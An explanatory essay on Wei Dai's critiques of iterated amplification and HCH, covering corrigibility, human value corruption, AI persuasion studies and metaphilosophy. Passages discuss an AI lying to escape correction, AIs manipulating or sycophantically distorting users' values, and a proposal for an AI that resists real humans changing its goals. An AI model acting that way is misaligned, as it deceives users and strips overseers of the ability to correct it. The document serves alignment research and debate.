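# Wei Dai's critiques of iterated amplification and HCH

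## How iterated amplification and HCH are meant to work

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for any person to judge. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped develop the now standard practice of training models on human feedback, proposed it in the 2010s and worked on it at OpenAI. Wei Dai is a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998 and has long written about decision theory and AI risk on the website LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. In 2018 and 2019 he argued there that Christiano's method requires more of people than they can provide.

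### Tasks that nobody can grade

Training a machine learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal comes from. In Go, a program can check who won. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks well or judge a machine's attempt at them. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but a transit planner might wait ten years for each data point.

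In practice, developers fall back on something they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. So the missing signal is a safety problem as well as a limit on what AI can do.

### One round of training

Call the human expert H and the model X. A round has two halves.

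During amplification, H receives a question Q and can ask copies of X for help. H writes a subquestion, X answers it, and H reads the answer before writing the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H composes an answer A to Q. Christiano and his co-authors treat H and the copies of X as a single system, Amplify(H, X).

In the distillation half, the developer trains X to predict A from Q alone, without the subquestions. The new X must produce in one step what the human and several helpers produced in many, and it may do so by a quite different method. The improved X then serves as the helper in the next round.

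At the start X answers at random, so H can deal only with questions simple enough to answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. At each stage H with copies of X does a little better than X alone, which gives X something to learn from. Training can continue even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

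Iterated amplification resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network would have picked, and then trained the network to predict those moves. In Go, however, the rules determine who wins. OpenAI explained in a plain-language summary of the method that the Go system reinforced a training signal that already existed, while iterated amplification has to build one. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the human splits questions up and puts the answers back together, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

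Having a person work through every training question would take far too much human labor, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's decisions and use it to generate most of the data. The "overseer" is the human, or the human aided by models, whose answers train the next model. The overseer need not be the "user", the person the finished system serves. In some versions, the overseer scores X's answers and X learns to earn high scores. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simpler version, in which X only imitates, "imitative amplification".

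### HCH, the idealised limit

If distillation were perfect, X would always learn to answer exactly as the overseer did. After one round, X would answer like H working alone. After two, it would answer like H with access to copies of H, and after three, like H with access to copies of H who have copies of their own. If the rounds continued forever, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in 2016) describes a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine.

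HCH defines the target of the training, though nobody could build it. Christiano thought it was the best way he had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the tree with a person who must say which of two designs for a public transit system is better. That person might ask which is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. Whoever receives the question about cost asks about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Whoever receives the question about construction asks for comparable projects and their costs, and someone further down looks up the price of a single tunnel. Each person combines the answers to their own questions and passes the result back up, so nobody has to understand the whole problem.

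If each person asks ten others, and the tree runs four levels below the person at the top, it holds 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 people, all copies of one person. Five perfect rounds of training, with ten subquestions per question, would produce a model that answers as this tree does.

Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops, since a Hugh who only passes each question on would create an endless chain of Hughs doing no work. Vaniver, a commenter, answered that it depends on how Hugh behaves. He said Hugh should answer whatever he can, split only the questions that are too complicated, and report back when he is stuck. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, HCH has no unique definition, and that someone would then have to rule out the bad solutions.

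People can only guess how much such a tree could achieve. Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed ten levels, ten queries each and one day of thinking per person. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to material too long to read, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was one of them, and pointed out that a day isn't long enough for one person to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether understanding can be spread across people who each have only a small part of it, and calculating the total thinking time doesn't settle that question.

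### Intent alignment and corrigibility

A capable tree is not useful if the model it trains works against its operator. Christiano calls an AI "aligned" with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. This narrow sense is now usually called intent alignment. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral and psychological mistakes.

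It is hard to define precisely what it means to try to do what someone wants, and small errors might build up over many rounds. Christiano's answer is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word for an AI that helps people to find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, clarify their own preferences and keep effective control of their resources. The word often has a much narrower meaning, such as an AI that lets people switch it off.

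Christiano argues that an agent with goals of its own will generally want its successors to share those goals, so if the goals are slightly wrong, the error persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent helps correct such errors, because even a rough idea of its overseer's preferences includes the fact that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. A developer therefore doesn't have to get the agent exactly right at the start, because a range of nearby starting points leads to the same place. He calls this "a broad basin of attraction", and compares the path of such systems to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, whereas other people picture a balance beam.

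He gave an example in a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, a 2018 post by Stuart Armstrong. Suppose an AI is steering a conversation to change Christiano's mind. He asks what it is trying to achieve, it tells him, he says he doesn't want to be influenced that way, and it stops. To escape correction, the AI would have to lie, and then lie again to keep its story consistent. That would be a far more blatant failure than the original one and should be easier to catch.

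This matters for iterated amplification because each round could shift the system's values a little. As long as no shift is large enough to destroy corrigibility, the system keeps trying to notice and manage the drift. The developer can then ask after each round whether the system is still corrigible, which is closer to a yes-or-no question than whether its values are exactly right.

Christiano describes the argument as "not at all formal", and grants that if an AI has to learn corrigibility from examples, what it learns may fail wherever machine learning fails, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The argument seems most convincing for flagrant offences such as lying, because an AI doesn't need a deep model of human nature to predict that people object to being lied to. It is less clear what the AI should predict when the overseer has no settled view. Wei Dai also doubted from early on that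 the basin would keep the user's values from drifting.

### Three assumptions

All of this relies on the large assumption that people behave well on the inputs they actually receive. Christiano hoped for good results from HCH only when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". In a tree of thousands or billions of people, somebody will receive a very strange message. Cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into passing the same answer up the tree.

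Their reasoning must also be able to settle the questions that matter, including philosophical ones. Even the transit problem involves deciding how much each person's convenience counts. An AI that helped shape the long-term future would face much harder questions of that kind, and if people can't make progress on them, it isn't obvious that more copies of the same people can.

The last assumption is that the tree can understand what a trained model knows, at a cost a developer could afford. Ordinary training can give a model knowledge that nobody has written down as an argument. An overseer who lacks that knowledge can't tell whether the model is using it well, and a method that avoids using it will lose to less careful competitors. Christiano's later work on "universality" attempts to define when a tree could know enough to oversee a model. The next three sections test these assumptions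 in turn.

### What became of the scheme

The experiments in the 2018 paper don't bear on any of the three. Christiano and colleagues trained small models on five toy problems, such as finding where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. This problem is easy to split, since applying a shuffle 40 times is the same as applying it 20 times and then 20 more. A hand-written algorithm split the problems in place of a human. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. The results show that the loop can be stable without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting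 real-world tasks.

By 2026 iterated amplification was one of several proposals for "scalable" or "amplified" oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also list AI critics, recursive reward modelling (in which models help people to evaluate other models), debate and Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers in light of written principles, is in practical use. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the same year as the amplification paper, and it has attracted more experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did better after hearing two opposed models than after questioning a single model that had been assigned the wrong answer half the time.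 *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites newer theoretical work on a "prover-estimator" form of debate, with conditions under which recursive debate stays sound.

Researchers are still experimenting with splitting tasks, but often have the AI do the splitting instead of the human. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training an AI to do it. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which a model splits the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Groups of three raters were right on 64.5% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that the model got wrong, this help lowered their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly checking its work. The study is therefore a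 poor test of Christiano's scheme, in which the human splits the task, but its results suggest that a model's wrong answers can mislead people who work from them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more telling failure. Raters had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively, and delegation led to the wrong answer on every one of these items. The model had split up the conversation's topic instead of the question about deception, which was lost before any human saw a subtask. Here too a model did the splitting, and better instructions might well fix the problem, but a human who splits a question badly would lose it in the same way.

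Some researchers have given up on the training method but kept part of the vision behind it. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes wrote in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* that he had never expected iterated amplification to work very well, and that the systems it produced would be too weak to matter much. He still wanted to save the idea of an AI that judges each plan by whether its current supervisor would approve of it. Such an AI would reject a plan to brainwash the supervisor, even if the supervisor would be pleased with it after being brainwashed.

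## Human safety problems and the corruption of values

Iterated amplification works only if the people in it behave well on the inputs they receive. Wei Dai questioned whether they would in two short posts from December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. The problem also affects other approaches to AI alignment. An AI could sincerely try to serve someone and still corrupt their values, by which Dai means leaving them with values they would reject if they could reflect well and free of manipulation.

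### How human values could fail like machine learning

The argument starts from two familiar weaknesses of machine learning. Models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or altered to cause mistakes. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph.

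Wei Dai's next premise is that people are in much the same position. Evolution and upbringing shaped human values in a narrow range of situations, and nobody designed them to work elsewhere. He calls flaws of this kind "human safety problems".

The last premise is that a helpful AI gives people new powers and options, perhaps faster than their moral thinking can keep up. If it tries to work out what someone most wants, it also has to search through possibilities, and may find one that appeals to them only because of a flaw in their judgement. In effect, it would be searching for adversarial examples unintentionally. An AI that is aligned with its user can therefore still be unsafe for that user.

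One commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because a grand theory of society might lead people to support killing a whole class of people even though it feels wrong. Wei Dai replied by asking what you should do if you were playing a game on a powerful computer and discovered that it had accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save its state first, if you never plan to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy? Nobody has had any practice judging such questions by gut feeling. Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because if shutting it down is fine, you could be wasting resources that would create more value elsewhere. Wei Dai granted that reflection often goes wrong too, and came to see intuition and reflection as checks on each other.

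Another reader asked how someone's values could be wrong. A classifier is wrong about a photograph because there is a fact about what the photograph shows, but there seems to be no standard for a person's values beyond the values themselves. Wei Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that values make sense only within a small region of possible situations and behave more or less randomly outside it. He compared the random part to values that someone holds because cosmic rays once hit their brain, and thought it would be wrong for an AI to maximize such values as the person's "real values".

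The reader expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Wei Dai partly accepted this, suggesting that people may apply their values to mental models of the world and be unable to model a situation that is too strange. But he added that the process that builds those models could also be fooled. He suggested that many ineffective charities fool the part of the brain that judges how much good an action does.

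The argument assumes that some ways of extending a person's values to new cases are better than others. Someone who rejects this assumption can still object to manipulation, but has less reason to fear values drifting without manipulation. A later commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the bad cases, and that they are already immune if they can. But people often recognise a mistake only afterwards, when it may be too late to undo what they've done.

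### How large the safe region is

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but thought that people should be able to notice a misleading input through explicit reasoning. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data.

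Wei Dai answered that explicit reasoning might reach the right conclusions given enough time and friendly discussion, but that it is often wrong in the short or medium run. Even in the long run, he said, perhaps only a small fraction of people would reach those conclusions. Intuition and reasoning can also err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He gave Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others without any help from AI. Shah agreed, on balance, that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist.

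Shah also mentioned that the same adversarial examples tend to fool different neural networks, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. If people are like neural networks in this way, that is a problem for HCH, because an argument that fools one copy of a person would probably fool the others.

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and asked what else the analogy was meant to show. Wei Dai said it had changed his view of how common such inputs are. He had thought of them as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but now thought that humans "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region", surrounded by a lot of bad behavior.

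Christiano described their remaining difference as a "mild quantitative disagreement" about the importance and tractability of various problems. He agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values, and he supported work on the problem. But he had spent years building intuitions about intent alignment that he couldn't easily pass on, and he thought he had a strong comparative advantage there. That is a good reason for him to work on intent alignment instead, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is. Neither of them had a way to measure the range of situations in which people behave sensibly.

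### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Wei Dai separates the harm that a well-meaning AI does by accident from the harm that other people's AIs do on purpose. His accidental cases include sudden power, stronger versions of video game and social media addiction, and wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, which the user may even have requested. People would invent some of these things without AI, but he expected AI to speed up their invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

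Wei Dai gave two reasons to doubt that a very intelligent AI would see the danger and avoid it. First, in some alignment schemes, the AI cares about value corruption only as much as its user does, and many users don't care much. Second, even if the user is very worried, the AI may face choices that it can't settle alone and can't ask the user about without influencing the answer. If it is very cautious, it may be paralysed or make many poor choices that merely look safe, but with too little caution it may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

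Accidental influence complicates Christiano's account of corrigibility. He could stop the AI that was steering a conversation because it told him its aim when he asked, but an AI that influences someone by accident has no such aim to report.

Deliberate corruption becomes likely if many AIs serve different owners. Wei Dai pointed out two asymmetries, one of which is between attack and defence. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the intended belief or become more useful to the attacker, so an AI can learn manipulation by trial and error. A defender needs an AI that can tell manipulation from useful information or honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference.

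The other asymmetry is between people with simple, fixed values and people who are morally uncertain. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind. Wei Dai can't do this, because he expects to need other people's arguments to improve his own views. Blocking only strangers wouldn't protect him either, since a friend might repeat something that someone else's AI had persuaded them of.

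Shah saw deliberate corruption as an instance of a more general problem, that competing AIs could do great harm even if each is aligned with its owner. He compared it to the risk of nuclear war and preferred to avoid the situation entirely, though he admitted that this seemed very hard. Wei Dai replied that AIs might settle most conflicts by cooperating, or even by verifiably merging. But he added that the terms would reflect how much power each side had beforehand, which favors simple values in a contest over people's values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), Shah called this plausible but was not confident either way.

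### The human as trainer and the human as user

Christiano's most substantial reply was that humans play two roles in iterated amplification. As trainers, they provide examples of corrigible reasoning, because nobody understands it well enough to write it down. As users, they are the people whose wishes the finished AI tries to serve.

He agreed that intent alignment requires solving safety problems in trainers. Developers can train these people and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining flaws. Safety problems in users are "something else altogether", since a developer can't replace the public with highly trained supervisors. For users he suggested research into what corrupts values, AIs that are especially good at helping people clarify what they want, and safer default settings in products that could manipulate people. Very wise people could also gain more influence. He expected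 AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first.

The distinction answers part of Wei Dai's objection, because a trainer under controlled conditions doesn't have to face every input that a user will meet. But it also complicates Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, which he had written with a single overseer in mind. When asked how the two fit together, he compared the overseer to a Google engineer and the user to a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer questions such as "What should the agent do to be corrigible to this customer?" Christiano said the result would probably be imperfect because the engineer's motives are. The questioner replied that such an AI would presumably refuse to help a customer rob a bank or to let the customer modify it, and suggested calling it "helpful"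 within Google's policies instead of corrigible.

Shah hoped that training the supervisors could deal with human safety problems more broadly. The AI would learn from them to consider whether people are ready for a technology before handing it over. Wei Dai objected that the supervisors would then have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training, and that so much power might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it was fatal.

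### An AI that answers to idealised humans

Wei Dai's own proposal relies on people who are safer than we are. He imagined a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of someone's brain) living among other emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. Nobody outside could manipulate these idealised humans, and they wouldn't have to face anything strange before they were ready. An AI's final goal could be to do what they would want after full reflection.

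Simulating all this would take far too much computing power, so his "hybrid approach" gives the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve the goal by learning from actual humans. If the actual humans later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to work out its goals from the idealised humans instead.

Shah initially trusted real people more, because someone in a sheltered environment may not understand what others are going through. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding acceptable in interrogations until he tried it himself. Christiano answered that idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah withdrew the objection. Christiano did mention others' concerns that the idealised humans might conclude they were in a simulation and act differently, or might be selfish and look after themselves instead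 of the real people they stand for.

The larger problem is that the proposal conflicts with ordinary corrigibility. Wei Dai wanted the AI to resist attempts by real humans to change its final goal, and to start protecting itself before it could detect any corruption. But if the developers had described the idealised humans wrongly, the AI would also resist attempts to fix that mistake.

Christiano thought it possible to avoid the conflict, because an AI is always corrigible to somebody, and that could be an idealised human. Wei Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI, and Christiano said yes. Wei Dai still saw some tension, because even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe, and an AI that understood philosophical reasoning for itself might do better. Inferring what the idealised humans want would also be a practical problem, because for a long time most of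 the AI's evidence would come from real people.

### Filtering out manipulation

Wei Dai and Christiano returned to deliberate corruption in 2021, in the comments on Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than Christiano expects and society handles AI more competently, but things still turn out worse. The story assumes that most people never encounter adversarial messages. Wei Dai asked how people could avoid such messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs.

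Christiano expected people to ignore most messages from strangers. Anyone who wanted to be heard might have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what each message was meant to achieve. He compared the problem to cybersecurity. He thought it might be too hard for civilization to cope with, but it didn't seem especially hard to him in principle.

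Wei Dai then described an attack that is harder to defend against. In this scenario, he tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts to spread it among his friends. The conversation looks like an ordinary philosophical discussion. It may lead Christiano to a false conclusion, but the error is philosophical, and neither Christiano nor his AI knows how to detect it.

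Christiano's answer was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker's AI writes many messages and picks the one most likely to change his mind, an equally capable AI on his side can predict the same effect. He gave a simple model:

- X is the judgement that Christiano would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement that he actually reaches after reading the attacker's message.
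- X″ is his AI's best guess at X after it has seen X′.

If Christiano's AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in a predictable direction. By a basic rule of probability, the AI's present estimate of X must equal its later estimate averaged over everything it might observe next. So if the AI can foresee that a message will make Christiano more favorable to some theory, it gives his new opinion correspondingly less weight.

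The result protects the AI's estimate, but Christiano may still change his mind. He also listed complications, including that nobody has defined ideal deliberation and that a corrigible AI does more than treat its user's opinions as evidence. The attacker may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't. The defender can then see that a message favors a conclusion, but can't tell whether the attacker chose it for that reason or whether honest discussion leads there. The defender never sees the messages the attacker threw away. Christiano thought the defender would notice after a few rounds that the errors all leaned the same way.

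Wei Dai worried that such defences could also harm honest people. Suppose Christiano's AI flags anything that an uncorrupted Wei Dai would be unlikely to say. If Wei Dai then changed his mind unexpectedly, his own AI might warn him that saying so could get him blocked. Moral progress would depend more on what the filters allow than on what people think. If the filters were bad, people might be unable to work together on better ones, because each could suspect the others of an attack.

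Christiano proposed postponing hard moral questions until the most dangerous period is over and, in the meantime, telling AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried more that people would keep arguing on the internet during that period than that they would be unable to trust each other again later.

### Whether human values have a basin of attraction

In 2022 Wei Dai raised the same concern about the basin argument. Even if a corrigible AI corrects its mistakes about the overseer's preferences, the overseer may be wrong about them too. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, or choose advisers who only confirm what they already believe. They might also have experiences, or modify their own minds, without realising the danger. A corrigible AI would faithfully help such a person. Wei Dai argued that the two together would end up with good values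 only if there were also a broad basin around the overseer's true values.

If that second basin exists, it weakens Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility, because an AI that had learned human values slightly wrong might also end up with the right ones.

One commenter replied that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess. Wei Dai doubted this, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear opposing arguments can use a perfectly obedient AI to lock in mistakes. With a value-learning AI, developers could perhaps inspect the values it had acquired and see that something was wrong. Another commenter guessed that there is a broad basin of attraction if people are careful enough. Wei Dai asked how likely that was, given his generous estimate that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how AI affects such questions.

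### Persuasion and sycophancy in practice

More recent experiments are relevant to the claim that it is easy to train models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model. Extra training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. One training method was almost exactly the attack that Christiano had imagined in 2021. A second model predicted which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and the participant received that one.

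The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month after people talked to a model, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

These results support the part of Wei Dai's first asymmetry that concerns attack, since a simple rating is enough to train a more persuasive model. They don't show that defence is harder, because nobody in the experiments had an AI to defend them. People can also change their opinion about a policy without changing their values, especially if they have just learned new facts about it, and a month is a short time to judge whether a change lasts.

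*Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using an automated classifier to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort value judgements, for example when users received firm verdicts on who was in the wrong in a relationship. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters and rose over time.

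The study measured the potential for harm within conversations. It didn't ask people about their values beforehand or follow them afterwards, so it can't show that anyone's values changed permanently. But users rated the risky conversations more highly than other conversations, which is a warning for any method that trains a model on approval. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the model's value judgements or on words it had written for them, and some said they regretted it. Users who had come to believe something false and appeared to have acted on it still gave high ratings.

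## Whether the scheme can get philosophy right

People who are safe from manipulation can still reason badly about hard questions, and a model that learns from them may do no better. Wei Dai thinks that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of value. He hopes to avoid this partly through metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right. Someone with "metaphilosophical competence" understands good philosophical reasoning well enough to carry it out reliably or hand it over to a machine.

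### A slow way to solve almost anything

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. For example, nobody has a procedure for deciding whether insects matter morally. People can at least notice that such a question is strange and try to reason their way to a good answer, whereas a machine learning model tends to extrapolate from its training more or less at random.

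As far as anyone knows, philosophy works for any kind of problem, but it is very slow. People have worked on some philosophical questions for thousands of years without settling them. Philosophy has therefore been most useful for finding faster methods. For example, people used it to work out how science should proceed, and then used science to answer individual questions. Metaphilosophy would use philosophy in the same way, to find a faster method for answering philosophical questions.

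In mathematics, a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of fixing mistakes. In philosophy there may always be another counterargument, and Wei Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can go back and change its output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct, but an onlooker never knows whether the current output is final. One reader gave the example of knowledge as justified true belief, a definition philosophers long accepted until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples.

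### Copying a method nobody understands

Iterated amplification trains a model on human reasoning, so it could copy the way people do philosophy without anyone having to understand it. To show why this is risky, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate the ones they have, and what they learn gradually changes how they do both.

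A developer might train a model only to evaluate arguments, and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Wei Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it is safe in the long run to leave out the other two activities, coming up with original ideas and changing one's way of thinking. Both look very hard to learn from data. Original philosophical ideas are rare, so there are few examples to train on, and changes in a philosopher's way of thinking happen inside the philosopher's head, where no training set can record them.

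HCH has particular trouble with those changes because each person in the tree works for a limited time and passes on only a written answer. If someone becomes better at judging arguments but can't explain how, they can't pass that improvement on to the others.

The developer would also need to know whether the copy was good enough. One commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning kept out of the training data. People would act only on conclusions that were acceptable under most of the models. Wei Dai replied that all the models might fail on some undiscovered class of problems, which nobody would know to test for. He thought it less risky to put leading philosophers and AI researchers in a safe environment and let them think without time pressure.

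### Progress that is easy to check

In December 2018 Wei Dai had expressed a related worry in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems take. For example, it takes some searching to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do. Roughly speaking, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form the class NP, which is near the bottom of the "polynomial hierarchy".

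Further up, a solution is harder to check. Imagine a game with two moves left and an enormous number of possible moves. Does the first player have a move that wins whatever the second player does? Naming the move doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to rule out every reply. If R is a test that a computer can run quickly, the levels look like this:

- NP: is there an x such that R(x) holds?
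- One level up: is there an x such that, for every y, R(x, y) holds?
- Two levels up: is there an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which R(x, y, z) holds?

Wei Dai used the hierarchy as an analogy for intellectual progress. He expected several alignment approaches to speed up mainly work that resembles problems low in the hierarchy. Philosophy may be higher up or outside it, or people may not know how to turn philosophical questions into ones with checkable answers.

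Wei Dai argued that an aligned AI could leave the world worse off than having no AI, by being good at the wrong things. He imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is brilliant at nuclear weapons technology but only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody developed the weapons, but if several nations have the AI, they will probably get the weapons sooner. He granted that unaligned AI could be worse still.

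Debate can in theory go much further up the polynomial hierarchy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that perfect debaters could convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which contains the whole hierarchy, even if the judge can only do quick checks. But their proof relies on the argument eventually reaching a claim that the judge can check. A philosophical dispute may never reach such a claim, because someone can challenge any step with an argument that nobody had considered.

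### Five routes to a good future

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He could at first think of only three ways for this to happen, and later added two that other people had suggested:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
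2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking, perhaps with help from AIs.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy. Their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have solved the problems, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

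Christiano's plan mainly follows the last route, though its training partly resembles the third. Wei Dai thought that something would probably go wrong on any of these routes because of competition, human flaws and the difficulty of coordinating.

One commenter, William_S, asked whether a merely "pretty good" future requires so much philosophy. Wei Dai admitted there was a significant chance of getting lucky, but didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk should rely on it. William_S eventually accepted the argument as a reason to put more work into philosophy, but not as proof that the future is doomed without it. That seems about right, since a list of difficult routes doesn't show how likely each is to fail.

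### When asking does harm

A corrigible AI that is unsure would naturally ask. Wei Dai doubted the last route partly because asking might itself corrupt the person. In a fast-moving world, the AI would have many questions, and considering some of them would change the person. Caution doesn't help much if neither the AI nor the person knows which questions are dangerous.

In an earlier exchange, Wei Dai told Rohin Shah that a much more powerful AI can't safely ask a person about just anything, because people may behave sensibly only on a narrow range of inputs. The AI has to break a big decision into questions the person can handle, then infer what they would have said about the whole decision. If it does this badly, it could corrupt the person or draw the wrong conclusion.

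Shah's answer then was to gradually expand what AIs do and have people deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact. In 2019 he added that a corrupting question would presumably also corrupt someone who thought of it without an AI. He suggested that the AI could help develop a theory of value corruption and hold back risky questions until the theory was complete. This would help a lot if the dangerous questions are easy to recognise, but otherwise the AI would already need some of the theory to tell which questions to hold back.

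Wei Dai thought that solving metaphilosophy, or basing the AI's goal on idealised humans, would leave more room for error, because an AI that used either method might later be able to undo damage to its user's values. Shah asked why a corrigible AI and its overseer couldn't adopt one of those methods together. Wei Dai worried that by then some of the damage might be permanent, because people whose values had been corrupted might never ask for the change.

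### Whether this is an alignment problem

Christiano didn't dispute that an aligned AI could make terrible philosophical mistakes, and in one discussion he gave several examples. An AI that understands consciousness no better than we do might, under competitive pressure, run simulations that turn out to contain an enormous amount of suffering. It might also give in to a threat to blow up the world when people would think, on reflection, that it should have refused. He didn't count these as alignment failures. He argued that people will face such problems whether or not they build AI, and that the solutions will probably have little to do with the techniques that stop an AI from killing everyone.

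Alex Zhu, who wrote *Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment*, did count them. In the same discussion, he argued that even a corrigible AI trying to do the right thing would by default be catastrophic if it wasn't good enough at working out what is right. It would at least have to know which actions were important enough to check with someone first. Christiano thought simple arguments would mostly be enough for that. It takes very little sophistication to see that signing a permanent agreement is a big deal, even though deciding whether to sign may take a great deal.

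Another participant doubted that iterated amplification would produce an AI with such even abilities, because splitting questions into small pieces may work better in some fields than others. At a given stage of training, the AI could then be very smart in some areas and surprisingly dumb in others. Wei Dai also pointed Shah to a second post by Zhu, *Acknowledging metaphilosophical competence may be insufficient for safe self-amplification*, as making a similar point to his own about caution, that knowing you might get philosophy wrong doesn't tell you how to proceed safely.

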